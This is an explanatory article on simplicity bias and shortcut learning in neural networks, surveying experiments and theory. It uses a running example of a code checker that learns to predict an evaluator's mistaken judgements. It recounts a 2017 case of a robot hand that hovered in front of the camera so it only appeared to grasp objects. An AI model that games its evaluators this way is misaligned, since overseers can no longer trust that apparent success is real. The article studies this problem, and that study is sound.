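# Simplicity bias and shortcut solutions: why a neural network may learn what looks correct instead of what is correct

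## Training data can be fitted in more than one way

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with functions that are simple by some stated measure, when more complicated functions would fit equally well. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. The simplest rule that fits the training data is sometimes a shortcut, so simplicity bias can lead a network to learn one and still pass every test its developers run.

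People train some AI systems by rewarding the answers they judge to be correct. Such a system can earn the reward by learning to answer correctly, or by learning which answers people will accept. These two solutions give the same answers wherever people are right, but different answers in new situations where people are wrong. Those tend to be the situations when people would most like to rely on the system.

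### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output. To train it, developers collect examples that each pair an input with a label, which is the output they want. For example, a chest X-ray might be paired with a note that the patient had pneumonia. A loss function measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels as a single number, the loss, which gradient descent then reduces. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that rewarded behaviour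 becomes more frequent.

A large network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back and test the network on those. A good score on this held-out test shows that the network has learned something that also works on new examples of the same kind. But developers usually split one collection at random, so any regularities in the training examples also appear in the held-out ones. The test therefore cannot show how the network copes with a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later, such as a move to a hospital with different scanners.

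In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a deliberately simple task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape was the intended solution, meaning the rule that the developers want the network to learn and that stays correct in new situations. Position and pixel count were shortcuts. But nothing in the pictures identifies shape as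 the intended rule, and someone who wanted to detect position could have used the same data.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the term underspecification for cases where several features of the input would each allow a perfect score on the training set, and the training set does not determine which of them the model should use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point in symbols. Let f(x; θ) be the output that a network with parameters θ computes from an input x. Problems can arise when there are two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, such that f(x; θ₁) and f(x; θ₂) both score well on the training inputs but differ on the inputs met later.

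θ₁ and θ₂ fit the training data equally well, so the training loss doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method more likely to find one solution than others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity bias is one example, and the network's architecture can introduce others. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so it had separate parameters for every position in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this design would have prevented the position shortcut, so the network would have learned a different rule from the same pictures and labels.

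### A model that checks code

A picture of a star is easy to label correctly. For harder tasks, the labels come from an evaluator, meaning any person, model or program whose judgement supplies the labels or rewards. Evaluators make mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who marks code snippets as correct or faulty. Developers train a model on these marks, hoping to get a tool that finds faults. They later apply it to code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

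Two solutions fit the engineer's marks. The model can learn to detect faults, or it can learn to predict what the engineer would say.

| Code | Engineer's judgement | Model that detects faults | Model that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no fault | correct | correct | correct |
| Easy, with a plain fault | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Hard, with a fault the engineer misses | correct | faulty | correct |

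Careful labelling does not solve the problem. If the developers throw out the hard snippets so that every remaining label is true, the model has only easy code to learn from, and both solutions reach the same loss on easy code. A held-out test on more easy code does not separate them either. Friedl and colleagues make the generous assumption that the training labels are always correct, and the outcome is still undetermined. They also prove a general theorem to the same effect. If the developers instead keep the hard snippets with the engineer's mistaken marks, the problem gets worse, because training then penalizes the model that detects faults for correct answers that contradict those marks.

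Hard snippets with true labels would separate the two solutions, but somebody has to know those labels. A more skilled engineer could supply some of them, though she would presumably have blind spots of her own on even harder snippets.

Friedl and colleagues call a model that answers with what the evaluator would judge correct an evaluation simulator. An honest reporter instead answers with its own best estimate of the truth, meaning the answer that its picture of the world makes most probable. Honesty is a weaker property than truthfulness, which they define as matching the facts. An honest code checker can therefore miss a fault, but it will not detect a fault and then report that the code is fine because the engineer would have thought so.

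### A grasp seen from one angle

A well-documented method and a briefly reported mishap, both from 2017, belong to the early history of training deep networks on human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks for which it was hard to write down a reward, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned to anticipate these choices. It assigned a number to each moment of a clip, on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

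exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the two sums are equal, the probability is one half; the further R₁ exceeds R₂, the closer it comes to one. The agent meanwhile learned to collect as much predicted reward as it could. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also described a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

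The method could not correct for the misleading camera angle by itself, because the reward predictor is trained to model the evaluator's judgement and the agent receives no other signal about the task. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This works for lapses of attention, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But a misleading camera angle produces the same mistake every time, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced it. Fixing the problem therefore required changing what the evaluators could see.

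There was a harmless version of the same limit in the simulated tasks of Christiano and colleagues. The standard reward for those tasks penalizes large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. The team removed the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque and so cannot express a preference about it. Their written instructions also told the contractors who compared the clips to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

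The robot hand example is limited evidence, because OpenAI described it in only a few sentences and a short animation and didn't report how often the behavior occurred. It does show that training on human approval can produce the appearance of success without the success, even with nothing more advanced than a robot arm and a single camera.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the code checker passes a program with a subtle fault. Nobody can tell from this one wrong answer which of three quite different explanations is correct.

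A code checker that misses a subtle fault may lack the ability to find it. Shah and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues also offer a provisional test, by which a model is capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to do the task well more quickly than learning from scratch would. The tuning can be a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. By this test, a code checker that improves sharply after a handful of examples of subtle faults already had the ability to find them.

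The model may instead have learned a shortcut in the input. For example, if the faulty snippets in the training set tended to have no comments, the model may pass any snippet that has them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was at each hospital.

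A system that learns a shortcut of this kind can keep its skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

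The remaining explanation is that the model has learned the engineer's judgement, and passes the program because the engineer would have passed it. This is also a shortcut on the broad definition, since it works in training and fails later, but the remedy from CoinRun is hard to apply here. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because the game still rewarded the agent for reaching it. The developers of the code checker would need correct labels for snippets the engineer gets wrong, but their labels come from the engineer.

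In practice, an input shortcut can be hard to distinguish from the evaluator's judgement. If the engineer trusts well-commented code too much, a model that looks for comments and a model that predicts her judgement will agree on a wide range of programs. The pattern of errors is probably the best way to tell them apart. A model that relies on comments should pass commented code even where the engineer would spot the fault at once, whereas an accurate evaluation simulator should make the same mistakes she does and no others.

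The central question is whether networks learn the evaluator's judgement instead of the task, and whether a preference for simple solutions makes this more likely. A network can learn the evaluator's judgement without any wish to deceive. Training the robot hand merely strengthened the movements that people preferred in the clips, including holding the hand in front of the camera, although OpenAI understandably wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators". Shah and colleagues state that, under their definition, a system can pursue an unintended goal without any internal representation of that goal or "desire" to pursue it. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish systems with an incentive to deceive from "otherwise benign" ones that may still fail to generalise honestly. A code checker with an excellent model of the engineer would pass the faulty program even if nothing in it corresponded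 to an intention to mislead her.

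## What simplicity means for a neural network

A preference for simple solutions may or may not push a code checker towards predicting the engineer, depending on what "simple" means. Researchers use at least six measures of simplicity. Some apply to the function a network computes, which is its complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Others apply to the parameters that produce the function, or to the training that finds it. The measures agree often enough that people speak of a single simplicity bias, but some functions are simple on one measure and complicated on another.

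### Six measures

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a solution. Its purest form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the function. A few words of code can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers estimate it with a compression program, usually Lempel-Ziv, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a sequence. A repetitive sequence needs only a small dictionary, so it counts as simple.

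Another measure of a function's simplicity is the share of a network's parameter settings that produce it. This share, written P(f), is the probability that a random setting yields the function, and a function with a large share counts as simple. Some functions have far larger shares than others because many different settings produce them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from settings to functions the parameter-function map. For a tiny network, a computer can go through every setting. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes such a count for a single artificial neuron with seven yes-or-no inputs and eight parameters of three bits each, which gives 2²⁴ settings, or about 17 million.

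Larger networks have too many settings to count, so Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion at random. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs allow 128 combinations, and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸. All the functions that came up often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. By extending the curve they observed, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the shares span about 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion samples can confirm only about ten of those directly. They relate a function's share to its description length with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

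P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the function. If a were 1, every extra bit of description would halve the largest share that a function could have. The bound is only a ceiling, so a function with a short description may still have a tiny share. It also doesn't prove that a particular network is biased, only what the bias should look like if there is one.

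Frequency is a measure of how rapidly the output changes as the input changes. Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs and compute the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their size:

C(f) = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. A function whose output changes gradually gets a low score. One whose output flips back and forth between neighbouring inputs gets a high score.

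The number of linear pieces in a function is a related measure of simplicity that suits the most common kind of network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most popular activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of a ReLU network with a single input is therefore made of connected straight segments, and fewer segments make a simpler function. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, cite a 2022 proof by Safran and colleagues that two-layer networks trained on one-dimensional data converge to a function with few linear pieces.

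Small weights are a property of the parameters, usually measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose a model multiplies two cues by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, and its only training example has both cues equal to 1 and a label of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 will fit. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where the squares add up to 2. The weights (2, 0) also fit, but their squares add up to 4. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit in linear models with at least as many features as examples, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. In the example above, the solution with the smallest weights uses both cues, although a rule that uses only one is arguably shorter to describe.

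Finally, simplicity is related to the order in which a network learns patterns. In several experiments that Tsoy and Konstantinov list, networks learned simple patterns before complicated ones, though further training may replace the early patterns. A pattern can also count as simple if a network needs only a few examples to learn it.

### Odd numbers and arbitrary cut-offs

Two invented rules each label the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 "yes" or "no". The first labels only the odd numbers "yes". The second uses four randomly chosen cut-offs and labels only the numbers from 138 to 412 and from 655 to 871 "yes".

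The odd-number rule has the shorter description, because a program for the cut-off rule has to store four arbitrary numbers at about ten bits each. But the odd-number rule's answer changes 999 times between 1 and 1,000, while the cut-off rule's changes only four times. The cut-off rule therefore has a much lower frequency and needs far fewer linear pieces, which makes it the simpler rule by those two measures.

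Standard networks seem to follow frequency in cases like this. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the sum by M and output whether the remainder was at most half of M, using M = 10, 7 and 4. The three rules are about equally short, but a smaller M makes the answer alternate faster. A ReLU network solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two, it reached perfect accuracy on the training examples but failed on new ones. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* describes similar earlier work on parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers trained a network on randomly selected strings of 16 to 128 bits and concluded that gradient-based methods basically cannot learn parity that way, even though a programmer could write the rule in one line.

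Such conflicts are unusual. Teney and colleagues found that their measures of frequency and compressibility correlated closely across randomly generated networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that different complexity measures correlate, but that they differ in which regularities they detect. It is therefore reasonable to expect a network to learn something simple, but risky to assume it will learn a particular rule because that rule has a short description in English.

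### Where the bias comes from

One explanation is that gradient descent itself finds simple functions. Tsoy and Konstantinov analyse a two-layer network whose weights start close to zero. At first, the network's output is also close to zero for every input, so each neuron grows almost independently of the others. A neuron grows faster the better its weights line up with a pattern in the data. Because the growth is exponential, neurons that point in the best few directions soon become much larger than the rest. They prove that these directions do not depend on the number of neurons, so even a very wide network starts out behaving like a small one. For one family of datasets, they also show that the bias becomes stronger late in training, but this result relies on an assumption that they tested experimentally and did not prove.

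Untrained networks can also be biased towards simple functions, so gradient descent can't be the whole explanation. In a 2024 paper, Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the functions they computed. Nearly every ReLU network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With other activation functions, such as the sine and the S-shaped tanh, complexity rose steeply as the researchers added layers or enlarged the weights. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, made the functions simpler in every type of network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, made the functions more complex. Adding neurons to a layer did not affect complexity.

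Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. Gradient descent could train it as easily as any other network, but it was practically useless because nothing steered it towards functions that work on new inputs. Chiang and colleagues had previously found that networks with randomly drawn weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce that result with a standard network but not with the unbiased one. This is good evidence that the architecture matters more than the search method.

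In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) examined how strong the bias toward simple functions has to be. They trained a network with seven yes-or-no inputs on 64 of the 128 possible combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test half. Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, because the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. In a standard network, however, each function's share of the parameter settings shrinks at about the same rate as K increases, so simple functions as a group are about as likely to come up as complex ones.

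To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used tanh activations and drew the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. The trained network made many more mistakes than the one with the stronger bias when the correct rule was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches particular functions about as often as random sampling does when only samples that fit the training data are counted. This suggests gradient descent is mostly a fast way of finding functions that already have large shares.

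The evidence from untrained networks does not refute the account of Tsoy and Konstantinov. Their analysis explains the order of learning, at least for two-layer networks, which cannot be inferred from a count of parameter settings. Gradient descent can also find complex functions that random sampling would practically never produce, and Teney and colleagues state that their results do not invalidate earlier work on its biases. Most of their networks were small. Their main check on a larger model used GPT-2, an early language model. With random weights, it produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens, the units of text that such models process, and changing its activation function made the sequences more or less complex. On balance, the architecture probably accounts for much of the bias, and gradient descent adds to it. If so, developers could weaken the bias by changing the architecture.

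### Tasks on which the bias does harm

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design new activation functions for particular datasets. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function from fresh random weights. An outer loop adjusted the activation function to improve accuracy on examples that the inner loop had not used. To measure the complexity of the resulting networks, the researchers drew straight lines between pairs of training inputs and added up the rises and falls in the output along each line.

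On four standard image classification datasets, the new activation functions did about as well as ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at something very close to the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. The researchers suggest that there was little to improve because the field had already tuned its networks to such tasks by trial and error.

The standard bias was a handicap in four other areas:

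- **Regression.** The networks had to output a picture's class number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, as a quantity instead of choosing among ten categories. ReLU networks did worse at this than at classifying the same pictures. The new activation functions improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
- **Tables of data.** Small changes in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly. On 16 real datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. New activation functions closed the gap.
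- **Arithmetic with remainders.** On one addition task, networks with a specially designed activation function learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A single activation function designed for 22 such tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLUs.
- **Competing cues.** When two parts of a picture both predicted the label, a change of activation function shifted which part the network relied on.

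These results show that simple functions are often the wrong ones, but they don't isolate simplicity as the cause in every case. The method searched for activation functions that improved accuracy, not ones that increased complexity. On one regression task, networks with old and new activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same measured complexity. Simple functions also suited some of the tabular datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on those. The networks were all small, and Teney and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to the most advanced architectures.

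### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

A fixed preference for simple functions cannot explain why a network sometimes drops a shortcut when it gets more training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with a two-part code. Imagine that a sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting the labels, and then whatever corrections the rule requires. A label to which the rule gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The total is

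total cost = bits for the rule + N × average bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples. The theory is that a network learns the rule with the lowest total cost. The cost of the rule is the same at any N, but the cost of its mistakes grows with every example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code checker could learn to pass any snippet with comments. This rule takes 10 bits to specify and is right 89% of the time. If its predictions have 89% confidence, encoding a label takes 0.17 bits when the rule is right and 3.18 bits when it is wrong, an average of half a bit per label. A rule that detects faults takes 110 bits to specify but is always right, so its labels take no additional bits.

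| Training snippets | Cost of relying on comments | Cost of detecting faults | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 + 20 = 30 bits | 110 bits | relying on comments |
| 200 | 10 + 100 = 110 bits | 110 bits | neither |
| 1,000 | 10 + 500 = 510 bits | 110 bits | detecting faults |

With 40 snippets, the mistakes are too few to justify the longer rule. Beyond 200, the longer rule pays for itself.

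But extra data helps only because the shortcut sometimes fails in training. If the comments had always matched the labels, relying on them would have taken 10 bits however many snippets there were, so more snippets of the same kind would have changed nothing. Predicting the engineer's labels is likewise a shortcut that never fails on easy code. On hard snippets that she mislabels, only the model that detects faults needs extra bits for corrections.

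Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one group of pictures, only the digits labelled 5 or more were red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. In one experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from the first group, so a network could be right 75% of the time using colour alone and every time using shape. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and switched to shape at about the number of examples the theory predicted.

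Another experiment showed that more data can also make a network less reliable. The two groups were the same size, so colour alone could not predict the label, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. They also added a column of pixels to the edge of each picture, with 50 patterns for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify a picture's group and then use colour to predict the label. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with a lot of data they switched to combining the patterns with colour. That rule fits the training data better than shape does, but it fails on pictures with unfamiliar patterns.

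The researchers repeated the comparison with noisier colours and with more or fewer patterns. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks shifted gradually from one cue to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

The correlation is impressive, but the two quantities it relates are somewhat less independent than they look. To estimate the complexity of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained new networks on growing amounts of data in which only one cue was informative. They then added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before the networks had fully learned the cue. By this estimate, a rule is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that a network's speed in learning each cue separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. It doesn't show that a description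 length defined independently of the network, such as the length of a computer program, would predict the same thing. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses its own separate cues.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, an earlier round of training on broad data, makes some complex rules easier to learn because the network already contains part of what they require. A language model could therefore easily learn a rule that would be hard for a new network.

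### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no function is simple in itself, because description length depends on the language. English has a single word for odd numbers. Another language could have a single word for the numbers from 138 to 412 and from 655 to 871, and no short way to say "odd". In that language the cut-off rule would be simpler. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity either. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, yet for any number of suitably chosen points, some value of α will reproduce any given yes-or-no labelling of them.

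The choice of programming language can change a function's Kolmogorov complexity only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so the function's shortest programs in two such languages differ in length by at most the size of a translator. The choice is therefore unimportant when one function needs vastly more bits than another. It can matter when the difference between two functions is small compared with the translator, and an argument about which of two rules a network will learn may well depend on a difference that small.

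Sterkenburg and colleagues are mainly concerned with the further step from "simple" to "likely to be right on new examples". Classical statistical learning theory justifies a similar step for whole classes of functions. If a class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a function from it that does well on enough training examples will probably do about as well on new ones from the same source. Deep networks do not meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard image networks could fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. More recent explanations of why these networks still generalise therefore appeal to the simplicity of the individual function each network learns, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

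They discuss several ways to defend the assumption. The world might be simple, although they find this too broad to explain much. People might introduce simple patterns when they collect and organise data. Or the assumption might hold only for particular kinds of data, such as photographs, whose statistical structure happens to suit deep networks. Teney and colleagues' results on tables and arithmetic fit this last view best.

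The objection is persuasive, but much of the concept still holds. An architecture and a way of drawing its parameters together determine P(f) and the average number of examples the network needs to learn a rule. The architecture and the training method in effect fix the language, and Sterkenburg and colleagues count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. Simplicity bias is then an empirical finding, because functions with high P(f) in ReLU networks also tend to compress well under Lempel-Ziv, an algorithm unrelated to neural networks. This is not the case for sine networks with large weights.

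Because of this objection, the argument about evaluators can't compare rules by the length of their English descriptions. "Say what the engineer would say" and "say whether the code is faulty" are both short sentences, but that doesn't show which rule a network will learn. Anyone who claims that one is simpler has to count the bits each rule takes to express in terms of what a particular network can already compute, including what it learned in pretraining.

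## Experiments on shortcut learning

One way to find out which of two rules a network learns is to train it on data that both rules fit, then test it on examples where they disagree. This is more direct than counting the bits the network needs for each rule, which is hard to do. Researchers have run such experiments on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. The networks often relied on whichever cue was easiest to extract, sometimes even when another cue predicted the labels better.

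### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data but fail on examples that differ systematically from it. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on which change in conditions is considered and on what the developers wanted. If the stars and moons always stayed in their usual corners, position would be a reliable way to tell them apart.

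To detect a shortcut, researchers need examples on which the rules a network might have learned give different answers. People shown a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant see a cat, but standard image networks classify it as an elephant because they rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues also recount a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

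Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that most current models struggle with. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a collection of such tests can't show how common shortcuts are. Experiments that control how well each cue predicts the label provide better evidence about which cues networks favour.

### Digits joined to photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by joining a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The digits were much easier to tell apart, but GoogLeNet, a standard network, still reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

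The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures. At test time, they replaced one half of each picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture, so the replaced half carried no information about the label. They measured performance by AUC, which is about 0.5 when a network's scores separate the two classes no better than chance and 1 when the separation is perfect.

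| Half replaced at random | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| Photograph | 1.00 |
| Digit | 0.50 to 0.54 |

The results were the same for two other pairings of digits and photographs. The networks lost practically all of their performance when the digit became uninformative. A network that used both halves would have kept some of it, so these networks had not used the photographs at all.

Replacing the photograph barely changed the networks' scores either. A network was as confident about a zero joined to a truck as about a zero joined to a car. A drop in confidence, which developers sometimes use to detect unfamiliar inputs, would therefore not have revealed the change. Tsoy and Konstantinov later used a version with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. Their results also suggest that training can erase any initial sensitivity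 a network had to the photographs.

Digits and photographs differ in many ways, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also made artificial datasets in which they could state exactly how simple each cue was. They measured simplicity by how few linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. The easy cue needed only a single threshold, with positive values in one class and negative values in the other. For the hard cues, the classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line, so the boundary needed several pieces. One experiment used one easy cue and 249 hard ones, each of which perfectly predicted the class. Randomising all 249 hard cues at once did not change the network's performance, so it had not learned to use them. Networks trained without the easy cue did learn the hard ones and reached 100% accuracy.

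The team proved a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network with one threshold cue, one three-band cue and many inputs of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the threshold cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band cue, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band cue have hardly moved from their random starting values. By this point the network makes almost no errors, so gradient descent has little loss left to reduce, which suggests why the network might never learn the second cue. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that the usual loss function for classification tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

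The bias persisted with four common activation functions, three training algorithms and a range of starting weights. The only change that made a noticeable difference was starting from a network that already relied on the banded cues. When trained on data that included the easy cue, this network learned that cue but kept some of its reliance on the bands. Earlier training can thus weaken a network's preference for an easy cue, at least in this setting.

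### Several equally valid cues

Experiments with only two cues make it difficult to tell why a network prefers one of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared four: the colour, size, shape and orientation of a simple figure on a black background. In their training pictures, all the cues varied together, so each one predicted the label perfectly. The test pictures mixed cues from different classes. Suppose that in training, figures in class 1 are always small, those in class 2 are always triangles and those in class 3 are always blue. Given a small blue triangle, a network will answer 1 if it relies on size, 2 if it relies on shape and 3 if it relies on colour.

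The researchers trained three quite different architectures ten times each, from different random starting points. All of them relied most on colour, with close to 100% accuracy when colour determined the correct answer. Two of the architectures made no use of the other cues, and their accuracy on those was one in three, the same as guessing. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the useful cues, the networks relied most on size.

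To estimate how complex each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for that cue. About 1,200 parameters were enough for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks preferred the cues in this same order, although four cues would match by chance one time in 24. The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of description length, and it depends on the kind of network.

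In a second experiment, the researchers took networks that already relied on a particular cue, shifted their parameters by varying distances in random directions, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. Those that had relied on shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. This supports the explanation that far more parameter settings produce colour-based rules than rules based on the other cues.

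The results on photographs of faces were less clear. Age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues dominated, and none could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on the ambiguous pictures. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another shortcut that nobody had labelled. In general, the method can only detect reliance on cues that the researchers have thought of.

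### Easy cues against reliable ones

Relying on colour in the equal-cue experiment did not reduce the networks' training accuracy, because every cue always indicated the correct label. Relying on an easy cue is a more serious problem when another cue predicts the labels better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by separately varying a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

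Each artificial example started with two numbers, one for the intended cue and one for the shortcut. The sign of the first matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the second matched it at most that often. The researchers multiplied each number by a chosen factor and spread the two across the same 100 inputs. A larger factor made a cue stand out more without making it match the label more often.

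Even an ideal classifier would use the weaker cue somewhat, since it carries some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only reliance beyond that as bias. When both cues were 90% reliable, networks favoured the more available one. They could also favour a less reliable shortcut if it was available enough. For example, they showed a clear bias towards a shortcut that was only 85% reliable but had a factor 64 times as large.

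This is good evidence that networks do not simply pick the most reliable cue. Using the shortcut alone would give the wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the intended cue alone, and the shortcut's only advantage was that it was easier to extract.

Networks without activation functions, which can compute only linear functions, showed little bias. Adding a single layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks points the same way. Let a be the factor that amplifies a cue, and let μ be a measure of its predictivity, chosen so that the cue is right with probability Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ReLU network then relies more on cue 1 than on cue 2 if

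a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

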